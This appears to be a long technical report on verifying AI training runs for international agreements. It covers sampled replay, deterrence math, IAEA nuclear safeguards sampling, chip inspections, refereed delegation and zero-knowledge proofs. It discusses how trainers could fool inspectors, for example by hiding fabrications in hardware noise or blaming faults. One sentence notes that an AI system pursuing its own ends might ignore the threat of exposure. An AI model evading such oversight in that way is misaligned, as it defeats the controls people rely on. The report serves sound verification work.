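The chance of exposure grows when a trainer cheats repeatedly. At 20 per cent per run, it reaches 67 per cent after five runs and 89 per cent after ten. But the gains accumulate too. If the trainer benefits from each successful cheat immediately, every new run has the same expected gain or loss as the first, so the deterrence condition doesn't change. With a loss of $G/4$ if caught and 20 per cent detection, a trainer who plans to cheat in ten runs, or until it is caught, can expect to net about $3.3\,G$, even though it will probably be caught.

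Repetition helps the inspector if the trainer must succeed many times to gain anything. Suppose it gains $G$ only if it cheats undetected in all ten runs. It then has an 11 per cent chance of success and an 89 per cent chance of being caught, so even a loss of $G/4$ is enough to deter it. Cankaya does not say how many secret training runs, or of what size, would defeat an agreement to slow down AI development, although the answer greatly affects how much replay the inspector needs.

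These figures also hold only if each run carries an independent chance of detection. Cankaya warns that a state could rehearse its attacks in secret on a copy of the verification system. Rehearsal wouldn't show the state which segments will be sampled, but it could help it find a kind of fabrication that replay fails to recognise. A fabrication that passes once will probably pass again, in which case the risk of exposure hardly grows with the number of runs.

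### High stakes and weak penalties

Deterrence is harder in an agreement between rival states, because one successful cheat might give a country a lasting military or economic lead. Replay can still deter cheating when the gain is large. If the gain is 99 times the loss from being caught, the inspector needs a 99 per cent chance of detection, which takes 459 draws when 1 per cent of segments are fabricated. But a decisive success might also put the cheater beyond punishment, and a powerful model would be just as useful after its owner was exposed. The loss would then shrink as the gain grows, and the cheater would keep the gain even if caught, so no amount of replay would be enough to deter it.

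Deterrence also does not stop a trainer who cheats anyway. Aumann and Lindell state that their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, a government that misjudges the odds or likes to gamble has an 80 per cent chance of cheating undetected. That may be tolerable if the government has overstated a training budget, but much less so if it has trained a model that endangers other countries. A commenter on Cankaya's draft adds that the threat of exposure might not restrain an AI system pursuing its own ends, because the system might not care about being found out later.

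Penalties on a powerful state may not be credible either. Deterrence depends on the loss the trainer expects, so a $4G$ penalty that other countries impose in only one of 16 cases deters no better than a certain penalty of $G/4$. The survey *Inspection games in arms control* describes how work on verification since 1985 has turned to the link between its technical and political sides, partly because of perceived failures of the nuclear non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea. The most believable response is probably one that other countries would want to make anyway, such as dropping their own limits on training. But a state that already hopes the agreement will collapse would hardly see that as a loss.

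The inspector can only guess at gains and losses, and a wrong guess may have serious consequences. Drawing a larger sample reduces the reliance on that guess and often takes little extra compute. In a run of 10,000 segments, going from 23 draws to 299 adds less than 3 per cent of the original training compute and raises the chance of detecting a 1 per cent fabrication from 21 to 95 per cent. It would seem reckless to save that much compute by making an important treaty depend on the estimate that $L$ is four times $G$. Cankaya, who relies heavily on deterrence, still recommends hundreds to thousands of checks in each audit period. The smaller sample is more attractive when the trainer needs only one false segment, because the inspector may not have enough compute to get close to a 95 per cent chance of detection.

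### Explaining a mismatch away

In a June 2026 draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues for deterrence on the grounds that a covert attacker is finished after a single failure, whereas one that doesn't mind being seen can keep trying. He concludes that defending against covert attackers takes far fewer resources, since random sampling has to catch only one instance of cheating.

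Cankaya also sees the main problem with this, which is that a mismatch could come from cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or a bug in the inspector's software. The trainer has less to fear from detection if it can plausibly blame a malfunction, but if the inspector treats every malfunction as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. He wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms beforehand and agree on a series of investigative steps that ends in a finding of either error or malice, though he does not yet specify the steps.

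Several readers thought this left the claim of low cost unproven. Cankaya's system would also use AI programs to judge whether a computation broke the rules, and one commenter expected these to raise so many false alarms that a cheater could persuade inspectors to ignore them. Another argued that a single hit is enough only if it really means cheating. This commenter thought a clever cheater would keep its violations about as large as the ordinary noise and rely on the inspector becoming so used to false alarms that they dismissed anomalies.

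Aumann and Lindell's definition supports the critics because it requires that the procedure practically never accuse an honest party. Otherwise, a caught cheater could blame a fault in the procedure. Replay with a tolerance for hardware noise doesn't automatically meet this requirement, so the sampling formula alone doesn't give the deterrence factor. Even if honest segments rarely fail replay, a cheater could cite those failures to dispute an accusation.

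The effect on deterrence can be large. Let $a$ be the chance that a mismatch caused by cheating leads to a finding of cheating, and suppose that a trainer who talks its way out keeps its gain. The condition becomes

$$p\,a \ge \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the trainer can explain away half of all mismatches, a loss of $4G$ requires 40 per cent detection instead of 20, or 51 draws instead of 23. With a loss of $G/4$, the inspector would need 160 per cent detection, which is impossible. Excuses therefore weaken deterrence most where penalties are already low. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2018), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, study a related problem in cyberwarfare, where the victim is unsure which of several possible attackers struck and wants to avoid retaliating against an innocent one. In their model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. Frequent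 hardware faults might similarly embolden a cheating trainer.

Some of the critics' points apply more to AI judges than to replay, which compares two sets of numbers. Saved checkpoints let an inspector re-check a sample of training with little compute, although the second commenter claimed this was impossible because each step depends on the previous ones. The commenter had better grounds for doubting that training can be repeated exactly. Cankaya's paper *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* finds that programs for running finished models can give exactly repeatable outputs if the inspector has the right information and the software avoids certain operations. For training, he suggests relying on audits of finished models until verification is ready.

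Exact replay would rule out rounding differences as an excuse for a mismatch, but not genuine hardware faults. If a chip made an error during the original run, the record contains the wrong result, and every correct replay will differ from it. Repeating the replay on other machines only rules out an error on the inspector's side.

More draws can help an inspector tell a hardware fault from repeated fabrication. Suppose a trainer fabricated ten of 1,000 segments and one of them turned up among the first 23 draws. Another 299 draws would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one more, and the trainer would struggle to blame two or three large mismatches on hardware faults. This works only if the rules require the trainer to keep all its checkpoints until the inquiry is over. It also fails if the trainer fabricated only one segment, because further replays would all succeed, just as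 they would after an isolated hardware fault. The inspector would then have to judge the case from that one mismatch.

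## What nuclear safeguards sampling offers as a model

An inspector who relies on deterrence has to guess what a trainer would gain by cheating and lose by getting caught. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, plans its inspections without such a guess. It bases them on how much missing material would matter and how likely inspectors should be to notice the loss. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) lists deterrence among its aims but considers it "essentially non-quantifiable".

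### How much missing material matters

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing before it can be used in a weapon, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for losses during processing, so they differ from the critical mass needed for a chain reaction.

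At each facility, inspectors try to verify that no significant quantity went missing during the accounting period. They also check periodically for sudden removals, because a late discovery may be useless. The IAEA estimates that a country with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days. Starting from spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and starting from low-enriched uranium would take three to twelve months.

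The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. For many countries, it now sets these targets individually, after analysing how each one could obtain weapon material. An inspector of training runs therefore has no single nuclear standard to copy.

### From a goal to a sample size

Inspectors divide the material into strata, which are groups of similar items such as containers of the same powder. For each stratum they need the number of items $N$, the average amount of material per item $x$, the goal quantity $M$ whose loss they want to detect, and the acceptable chance $\beta$ of missing that loss. The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) treats $M$ as an input set outside the calculation. $M$ is often one significant quantity.

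The manual's reasoning starts with the diverter, who removes material but leaves the records unchanged. Every item that no longer matches its record could expose the theft, so the diverter wants as few of them as possible and empties each one completely. That takes $d = M/x$ items, rounded up. If inspectors measure $n$ of the $N$ items, each empty one escapes with probability $1-n/N$, and all $d$ escape with a probability of about

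$$\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^d$$

This has the same form as the chance that independent selection misses every fabricated segment of a training run. Setting it equal to $\beta$ and solving for $n$ gives the IAEA's formula:

$$n = N\left(1-\beta^{1/d}\right)$$

Suppose a store holds 500 items with 2 kg of plutonium each, $M$ is 8 kg and $\beta$ is 0.1. The diverter has to empty four items, so

$$n = 500\left(1-0.1^{1/4}\right) \approx 218.8$$

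which rounds up to 219. The exact calculation also gives 219. For 50 per cent detection the inspectors would need 80 items, and for 20 per cent only 28.

To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of less than 1 per cent of the plutonium, the inspectors must therefore measure 44 per cent of the items. The share is the same in a bigger store. With 5,000 such items they would have to measure 2,189, because emptying four containers would still yield enough plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors thus face the harder version of the sampling problem, in which the cheater needs to falsify a fixed number of items rather than a fixed share.

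Finding a single false item counts as detection. The IAEA can then draw a follow-up sample to find out how far the problem extends, much as an inspector of a training run might replay more segments after a mismatch.

### Coarse and fine instruments

The figure of 219 depends on the inspectors recognising every emptied item they measure. If their instrument notices only large shortfalls, a diverter can take a little from many items instead. The IAEA distinguishes three kinds of defect:

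- A gross defect means that all or most of the declared material is missing from an item.
- A partial defect means that a substantial part is missing but some of the material is still there.
- A bias defect means that only a small fraction is missing.

Quick, coarse checks can find gross defects. One example in the manual is tipping a container to feel whether it weighs about the right amount. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) describes viewing devices that detect the faint light spent fuel gives off under water. The IAEA has approved the devices for confirming that the fuel is there, but only as a check for gross defects.

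Detecting smaller shortfalls requires more accurate measurements. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, methods that leave the material intact have errors of 1 to 10 per cent, while laboratory analysis of samples typically reduces this to between 0.1 and 1 per cent. But laboratory analysis takes longer and costs more, so inspectors want to use it on as few items as they can.

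Under the IAEA manual's cautious rule, inspectors may rely on an instrument to detect only shortfalls greater than about four times its standard error. If the standard error is 5 per cent, that means shortfalls above about 20 per cent. Inspectors then need the next, finer instrument to detect a diverter who takes just under 20 per cent from each item.

Applied to the store of 500 items, and assuming that tipping reveals when more than half the contents are missing, the rule gives the following plan for 90 per cent detection:

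| Check | Shortfall it reliably reveals | Diversion it must catch | Items to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping the container | More than 50% | 4 items emptied | 219 |
| Measurement with 5% error | More than 20% | About half taken from 8 items | 126 |
| Laboratory analysis with 0.5% error | More than 2% | About a fifth taken from 20 items | 55 |

Inspectors can use the same items for several checks. The inspectors tip 219 containers, measure 126 of those and send samples from 55 of the 126 to the laboratory. Laboratory analysis is the most expensive method but needs the smallest sample, because a diverter who takes little from each item must tamper with many. *SAMPLAN* (Bevill, Binner and Norman) describes an IAEA software tool for such plans, which must reach the required detection probability with as little inspection time, shipping and laboratory work as possible.

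Even this plan could miss a diverter who took 16 g from each of the 500 items. The total would be 8 kg, but each item would be only 0.8 per cent short, too little for any single measurement to reveal reliably. Inspectors therefore also add up the differences between declared and measured amounts and project the total to the whole stratum. Random errors largely cancel in the sum, while a steady shortfall accumulates. A badly calibrated instrument also produces a steady difference, so taking more measurements helps only up to a point.

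### The same plan for a training record

Most of these terms have a counterpart in sampled replay:

| Nuclear safeguards | Sampled replay |
|---|---|
| Stratum of $N$ items | Run of $N$ segments |
| Declared contents of an item | Declared end of a segment |
| Goal quantity $M$ | Smallest fabrication worth catching |
| Material per item $x$ | Amount of training in a segment |
| Number of false items $d = M/x$ | Number of fabricated segments $d$ |
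| Measuring an item | Replaying a segment |
| Threshold for an alarm | Tolerance |

*Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans* (Krieger and Avenhaus, 2019) analyses item-by-item tests, in which inspectors compare an item's reported amount with the measured one and investigate the item if the difference exceeds a threshold. A replay applies the same kind of test to the reported weights and the recomputed ones.

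The IAEA glossary separates the chance of selecting a false item from the chance of identifying it as false once selected. The detection probability combines both, so a sample planned for 90 per cent detection can achieve less if the measurements are poor. An inspector of training should make the same distinction, because a fabricated segment could be selected and still pass replay. The IAEA also sets the false alarm probability in advance, typically at around 1 per cent.

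The mailbox declaration is the nuclear counterpart of a commitment. Operators of some fuel factories submit their operating data to an electronic mailbox almost in real time, and inspectors arrive at random with little notice. An operator therefore has to report its figures before knowing which ones inspectors will check. The random visits also make it harder to fill a gap during an inspection by borrowing material from another factory. A trainer would be doing something similar if it computed missing segments only after seeing which ones had been drawn.

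Combining coarse and fine checks, as nuclear inspectors do, is harder to copy. The memorisation tests of Choi and colleagues take little compute, but they can't serve as the coarse check for added data because they miss it altogether, while a coarse nuclear instrument misses only small shortfalls. The sample for replay therefore has to be large enough to catch additions of any size on its own.

The work per item also differs. Weighing a container takes about as long whether it holds 2 kg or 0.5 kg, but replaying a segment takes compute in proportion to its length. If the 1,000 kg of plutonium were in 2,000 containers of 0.5 kg instead of 500 containers of 2 kg, inspectors would have to measure 269 containers instead of 219. In replay, making the segments a quarter as long would reduce the compute by more than two thirds, because the 269 segments would make up only 13 per cent of the total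 instead of 44 per cent.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that nobody has agreed on a significant quantity for training steps. The 8 kg figure for plutonium comes from the physics of bombs and the losses in making them. For training, the right limit might be a share of the run, an amount of compute or an amount of forbidden data, depending on what the rules are meant to prevent.

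The number of segments to replay depends heavily on how many the trainer is assumed to need to fabricate. In a run of 1,000 segments, the IAEA's formula gives 23 replays for a 90 per cent chance of detection if the trainer has to fabricate 100 segments, but 900 if fabricating one is enough.

Segments are also less interchangeable than containers of plutonium, and variation among containers already causes the IAEA some trouble. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines the standard assumption that every item in a stratum holds the same mass. If three of the 500 containers held 2.7 kg instead of 2 kg, a diverter could get 8 kg by emptying those three. The planned sample of 219 would then detect the theft only 82 per cent of the time.

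When the differences between items are known, strata solve this problem neatly. In stratum $i$, the formula tells the inspectors to measure enough items that each false one escapes with probability $\beta^{x_i/M}$. To take an amount $M_i$ from that stratum, the diverter has to empty $M_i/x_i$ items, which all escape with probability

$$\left(\beta^{x_i/M}\right)^{M_i/x_i} = \beta^{M_i/M}$$

If the diverter spreads the theft over several strata, these probabilities multiply, so the exponents add. Once the total stolen reaches $M$, the chance of escape is $\beta$, however the diverter divided the theft.

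An inspector could use the same method to weight a sample of training segments. In the earlier example, 100 segments are worth 3 units each to a cheater and 900 are worth 1 unit each. If only a fabrication worth at least 10 units matters, the inspector needs to replay 50 of the valuable segments and 186 of the ordinary ones, 236 in total, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. Uniform selection would take 438 replays, because the inspector would have to plan for a trainer who needs to falsify only four of the valuable segments.

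The calculation works only if the values of segments can be added together, as kilograms of nuclear material can. This is roughly true when the trainer skips computation, but not when the trainer joins two unrelated runs, because a single false segment then provides the whole gain. The value of that segment depends on what the trainer does elsewhere in the run, so the inspector cannot assign it a weight in advance.

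Nuclear inspectors can also check the material balance, which doesn't depend on finding a false item. Opening stock plus receipts minus shipments should equal closing stock, apart from measurement error. A large gap suggests that material is missing, even if every sampled container is in order. Training steps have no such balance, and the nearest equivalent is probably the accounting for all of a trainer's compute that Baker and colleagues discuss.

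Someone who diverts plutonium still needs time to build a weapon, which gives inspectors a chance to react. The owner of a finished model can use or copy it the same day, so inspectors who want to prevent its use must check segments during training.

### Sampling chips instead of segments

Nuclear safeguards sampling fits the hash-storing chips in Shavit's design better than it fits training segments. Chips of one type are interchangeable, and each can do at most a known amount of computation per day. A legal limit on training compute also provides a goal quantity.

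The IAEA's $M$ corresponds to the size of the forbidden run, which Shavit measures in arithmetic operations and calls $H$. If each chip performs $a$ operations a day and the run lasts $T$ days, each chip contributes $x = aT$ operations. The trainer therefore needs at least $d = H/(aT)$ of its $C$ chips.

An inspected chip reveals the run only if it saved a hash of the model's weights while taking part. If chips save $\lambda$ hashes a day on average, at random moments, the chance that a chip saves at least one in a period of $T_m$ days is $1-e^{-\lambda T_m}$. To detect the run with probability $p$ within $T_m$ days of its end, the inspectors must examine

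$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1-\frac{H}{aTC}\left(1-e^{-\lambda T_m}\right)\right)}\cdot\frac{T_m}{T}$$

chips in each period. Apart from the last factor, this is the basic sampling formula, with the share of incriminating chips in place of the share of fabricated segments. The last factor reflects that a long run goes through several rounds of inspection.

Shavit assumes that the trainer uses every chip at full capacity, which minimises the number of chips and so favours a trainer who cheats. Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the trainer, because each chip then faces more inspections. He also assumes that the inspectors know about every chip, can tell when someone has tampered with one, and can prove a violation from a single hash.

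His guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the size $H$. A hash from the first half of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the trainer could have stopped before reaching the limit. Inspectors who want to detect every run above a given limit can set $H$ to half that limit, but then they need to examine about twice as many chips.

To estimate the staff needed for worldwide inspections, Shavit assumed there were ten million chips, more than five times the global stock in 2022, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. He wanted a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of about $10^{25}$ operations within 30 days of its end, with each chip saving a hash every ten days on average. A run of that size would occupy about 1,270 of these chips for 30 days, and about 95 per cent of them would save at least one hash. Inspectors would need to examine around 19,000 chips every 30 days, or 232,000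 a year. The IAEA's formula gives nearly the same number.

Shavit estimated that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners brought them to a central site. At that rate, the checks would require about 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The estimate of 232 inspectors for a limit of $10^{25}$ operations dates from 2023 and depends heavily on the size of the run and the world's supply of chips. On the same assumptions, detecting a run the size of GPT-3's, about $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, would take roughly 7,300 inspectors, while a run of $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ operations would take 18. If the world's total chip capacity grew tenfold and the limit stayed at $10^{25}$, the number of inspectors needed would rise to about 2,320. The figure of 1,000 chips per inspector per year is also a guess. At that rate, an inspector would check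 about four chips every working day, examining each one's serial number, saved hashes and any signs of tampering.

Collusion could raise the number of chips an inspector needs to sample from a single country or company. If several owners each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run, a much smaller share of any one owner's chips will be incriminating. Shavit suggests treating all owners as one and sampling from the global stock, which is the case his estimate covers.

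The 232 inspectors would only examine chips. The owner would also have to produce a matching training record for every hash the inspectors found, even one from a small, permitted run, because nobody can tell from a hash how large the run was. Checking those records would require more staff and compute.

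## The case for checking every step instead of a sample

If a trainer can get what it wants by falsifying one segment of 1,000, an inspector has to replay 950 segments for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. Critics of sampling conclude that it should not be the main safeguard when a few altered steps matter, and that the evidence should cover the whole run. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) think that the methods of Jia and colleagues and of Choi and colleagues may suit only low-value tasks, because the methods lack rigorous guarantees.

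Several methods cover every step of a training run. A second party can repeat the run, a program on the trainer's machines can record every update, or the trainer can prove mathematically that each update was correct. These methods differ greatly in how much compute they need and in what the inspector has to trust.

### A second run and a referee

Verde is a system for refereed delegation, in which two trainers carry out the same run and a referee with little compute decides who is right if their results differ. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described refereed delegation for ordinary computer programs in 2013. If two runs start from the same state and end in different ones, they must diverge at some first step, and the referee only has to find and check that step.

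The client fixes the initial weights, data, optimizer and other settings. Each trainer then sends the referee a hash of its final state. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result; otherwise, it first looks for the disputed step.

Hashing the state after every step would take too long for a large model. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, Arun and colleagues measured about 15 seconds per hash on an ordinary processor. The trainers therefore save checkpoints at intervals during the run and fill in the detail only where they disagree. Suppose a run has a million steps and each trainer saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints:

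1. Both trainers send their 100 hashes. The referee finds the last checkpoint on which they agree, which narrows the dispute to 10,000 steps.
2. Both re-run those 10,000 steps and send 100 new hashes, which narrows it to 100 steps.
3. Both re-run those 100 steps and hash the state after each one, which leaves a single step.

Each trainer repeats 10,100 steps, or about 1 per cent of the run. With 20 checkpoints per round instead of 100, each would repeat about 5 per cent but store a fifth as much.

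Running the disputed step itself would require the referee to have the full checkpoint and a machine big enough to train the model, so Verde divides the step into operators, such as single matrix multiplications. Each trainer hashes the inputs and outputs of every operator in order, and the referee finds the first operator where the two lists of hashes differ. Each trainer's checkpoint hash from the earlier rounds is the Merkle root of its list, so it can't change its account of the step at this point.

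The referee's next move depends on how the two accounts of that operator differ, as Arun and colleagues explain:

- If the trainers describe different operators or connections, the referee looks up the right one in the model's specification.
- If they used different inputs, each must supply a hash path showing where its input came from. Both have already agreed on the starting checkpoint and all earlier operators, so only the honest trainer can do this.
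- If they started with the same inputs but got different outputs, the referee runs the operator.

Only the last case requires the referee to do any of the model's arithmetic, and it takes roughly a hundredth of the compute for the whole step.

This procedure exposes even a single false step if the other trainer is honest and the step changed the final weights. A trainer who joined two unrelated runs would lose the dispute, because honest training from the declared start would not produce the submitted model.

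If both trainers report the same false result, there is no dispute and the referee accepts it. If they cheat in different ways, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's false result. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a pool of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, for example by renting the same data centre. The method also requires paying the second trainer.

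Rival governments would be unlikely to collude, but one would have to give the other all its data and code. Verde suits a client who owns the training job and can share it with anyone, whereas an inspector is checking a job whose secret data and code belong to the party under inspection.

The second run at least doubles the compute, and both trainers must use software that gives bit-for-bit identical results on different chips. With this software, training a Llama model with 1 billion weights on an Nvidia A100 chip took 67 per cent longer, so the two runs together would take about 3.3 times the compute of one ordinary run. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights took 126 per cent longer, which would bring the total to about 4.5 times. These tests used one chip at a time and 32-bit numbers, whereas large runs use thousands of chips and usually lower precision.

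For an inspector, Verde amounts to a full replay plus a way to settle disputes with little compute, and the dispute resolution may be the more useful part. Suppose an inspector replays a sampled segment and finds a mismatch, and the trainer blames the inspector's software. If exact replay is possible, the two sides could narrow the dispute to one operator, and a neutral referee could check it and tell other countries whose calculation was wrong. This wouldn't rule out a chip error during the original run.

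### A record of every update

Training Witnesses, Liu and Sharma's system, doesn't require a second run. A program on the trainer's machines records every update and has about 1 per cent of them replayed while training continues. Each record contains a hash of the batch, plus hashes of the optimizer state and sketches of the weights from before and after the update.

To make the sketch, the program multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed, narrow matrix $Q$ and hashes the result:

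$$\text{sketch} = H(\theta Q), \qquad Q^{\mathsf T}Q = I$$

The sketch after one update must match the sketch before the next, so the trainer can't freely swap the weights between updates. A change $\Delta$ to the weights leaves the sketch unchanged only if $\Delta Q = 0$. If $Q$ has $l$ columns and random entries, any $l$ of its rows are almost certainly linearly independent, so every non-zero row of $\Delta$ must have at least $l+1$ non-zero entries. For a matrix 2,048 weights wide and a sketch of 21 columns, about 1 per cent of the width, the trainer would have to change at least 22 weights in every row it touches to go undetected.

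Liu and Sharma also attacked the sketch directly. They tried to change how a model with 100 million weights behaved on chosen texts while keeping its sketch and its other behaviour the same. The sketch check caught every altered model they report. This is encouraging, but a handful of attacks on one small model can't show that a better attack would fail.

A matching sketch does not show that an update was correct. If the trainer makes a false update, the sketches before and after it still match those of the neighbouring updates. The sketches record how the weights changed, but only replay can show whether the declared batch caused the change. At a 1 per cent replay rate, a single false update has a 99 per cent chance of going undetected, so a trainer who joined two runs through one such update would probably not be caught.

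Training Witnesses links each update to the next without storing a checkpoint each time. The machine keeps the state before an update only until the program decides whether to replay it. This saves a lot of storage, but nobody can later replay an update that the program skipped.

Liu and Sharma measured at most 19 per cent more training time and 11 per cent more memory, including the replays, for a model with 2.02 billion weights on two Nvidia H100 chips. The overhead was lowest when the model was split across chips, because the system could do its extra copying while the chips exchanged data. Checking the finished record takes one processor core and a fixed amount of memory. Nobody has yet reported results for much larger models.

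The replays run on the trainer's own machines, so the inspector has to trust the program that signs the records and chooses the updates. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot imitate this program, extract its code or alter it unnoticed. Their formal proofs assume a virtual machine that proves cryptographically that it ran the right code. For speed, the working system instead uses obfuscation, which makes the code very hard to understand. That seems adequate for the public leaderboard of research results they built. It is much less reassuring against a government that controls the machines and can spend months taking the program apart, since a single success would let it sign any record.

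Special hardware could replace the obfuscated program. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can use a key from the manufacturer to certify which code it is running. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a fine-tuning system by Jin, Zhang and colleagues that uses such hardware. The trainer commits to the numbers that pass between blocks of the model, and the trusted hardware later re-executes a sample of the blocks. This adds 11 to 36 per cent to the training cost.

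The inspector then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. Su and colleagues cite research showing that AI workloads on such hardware can still be open to attack. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) add that only a few firms make the chips, which complicates a treaty between countries that don't trust each other's suppliers. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years.

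### Proving every update mathematically

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a second trainer or a chip manufacturer. The trainer commits to the weights and data, performs the update and produces a short proof that the new weights follow from the old ones. With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector can check this without seeing the weights or the data. A false update has a negligible chance of passing if the underlying cryptography is sound.

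Choi and colleagues rejected cryptographic proofs of training as too slow in 2023. That same year, *zkDL* (2023) introduced what its developers called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. The largest model in Xia and colleagues' overview of training proofs has 13 billion weights, but the system that handles it, VeriLoRA, proves only LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran it on longer inputs, proving a step of the largest model took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has. A competing system reports 17 to 31 seconds per step but does not give the size of its model.

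Proving full training would take more computation, because all the weights change at every step and the trainer can't reuse its commitment to them. Arun and colleagues say that proofs take 10,000 times the original computation or more. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate of about 500,000 times for large training runs.

Much of the slowness comes from the arithmetic. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use whole numbers about 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, so proving one LoRA step of a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, though the system processes only one layer at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) names gradients, optimizer states and random sampling as the reasons training is harder to prove than running a model.

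Existing systems also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic before generating a proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. That may be acceptable for showing how a model answers a question, but an inspector of training wants to know which computation the trainer ran.

Even checking the proofs can be slow. In Xia and colleagues' tests, checking a VeriLoRA proof took 14 to 31 per cent as long as producing it. If producing a proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step, checking it takes well over 100 times as long as repeating the step. An inspector allowed to see the data would therefore do better to replay the step.

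### Why some proofs cover only a sample

If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much compute as running it, proving one step in a thousand doubles the compute for the whole run. Some designers have therefore returned to sampling. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two such systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, which prove randomly chosen parts of the training, so detection is only probabilistic. Xia and colleagues recommend that future systems commit to everything during training and prove only the steps that an auditor later asks about.

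Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose the most ambitious plan of this kind. At every step, the trainer would commit to six sets of intermediate values per layer. Devices on the network would separately hash the traffic between machines, because the trainer could otherwise commit to a consistent set of invented numbers. The auditor would then pick a random step and random entries in its results, and the trainer would prove that those entries are correct under the chips' own arithmetic.

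The plan samples twice, first choosing steps and then choosing entries within each step's result. If 1 per cent of a result's entries are wrong, proving 4,605 random entries is nearly certain to expose the error, by the same formula that gives the number of segments to replay. If only 0.01 per cent are wrong, the chance falls to about 37 per cent. The choice of steps matters even more, because an auditor who challenges 1,000 steps of a million-step run has a 0.1 per cent chance of selecting a single false step.

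They estimate that the system would add 2 to 10 per cent to the trainer's overhead for a model with 405 billion weights, and that a working prototype is about three years away. Nobody has built the system, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving that the gradients were calculated correctly for a model with a million or more weights, which they say nobody has done. They presumably mean in the chips' own arithmetic, since VeriLoRA already does this for larger models using whole numbers.

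*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove every training step by checking only the finished model. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor chooses some texts, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations take 131 seconds to prove, however long the training lasted. But the proof doesn't show how the trainer made the model, so one trained on forbidden data could pass as easily as any other.

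### The reply from those who favour sampling

The table compares the methods on a single false step, the case that most worries critics of sampling. It assumes that a replay always detects a false segment.

| Method | Chance of exposing one false step | What the inspector must trust | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled replay | The share of segments replayed | The random draw and the machines used for replay | The same share of the run's compute, plus storage |
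| Verde | Certain if the other trainer is honest | At least one of the two trainers, and the referee | At least one more run, or about 2.3 in the test with 1 billion weights |
| Training Witnesses | 1% as tested | An obfuscated program on the trainer's machines | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Proof of every step | Practically certain | Cryptography | About 1,000 runs for LoRA fine-tuning, more for full training |
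| Sampled proofs, as planned by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | The share of steps challenged | Cryptography and network devices | An estimated 2–10% for the trainer |

Su and colleagues argue that proofs still require too much computation for routine use on large models. Their own system of random replays and deposits took 14.3 per cent more computation than unverified training. However, it works only if most of the committee replaying the training is honest and the trainer cares about the deposit, whereas Verde needs only one honest trainer.

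Supporters of sampling can also point out that the alternatives that don't take too much compute also rely on sampling. The system with trusted hardware, the plan for sampled proofs and Training Witnesses all collect evidence at every step but recompute only a few steps. This evidence makes the record harder to change, which a good commitment already does to some extent, but finding a false computation still depends on sampling the right step.

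Replay also checks far more training than proofs do for the same compute. Proving one LoRA step with VeriLoRA takes about as long as repeating 1,000 of them. If ten of 1,000 segments are false, replaying 258 random segments gives a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, and uses about a quarter of the original run's compute. Proving those 258 segments instead would take as much compute as 258 whole runs. The extra compute makes sense only if the trainer refuses to show the data to anyone, even inside an isolated cluster like the one Shavit proposed.

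Verde is a stronger case for checking every step, because it catches even a single false step and takes a practical amount of compute. But it requires a second training run, and an inspector could use the same compute to replay every segment of the first. The inspector could replay many segments at once, since each starts from a declared checkpoint, whereas a second trainer has to work through the run in order. The replays also would not have to match the record exactly.

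Full replay makes sense for a particular model when one false segment would be enough to defeat a rule. Sampling 950 of 1,000 segments would give a 95 per cent chance of catching that segment but save only 5 per cent of the compute. Full replay is impractical for routine checks, and whether sampling is enough for them depends on how much of a run a cheater has to falsify.

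## How much of a run must be fabricated to gain anything

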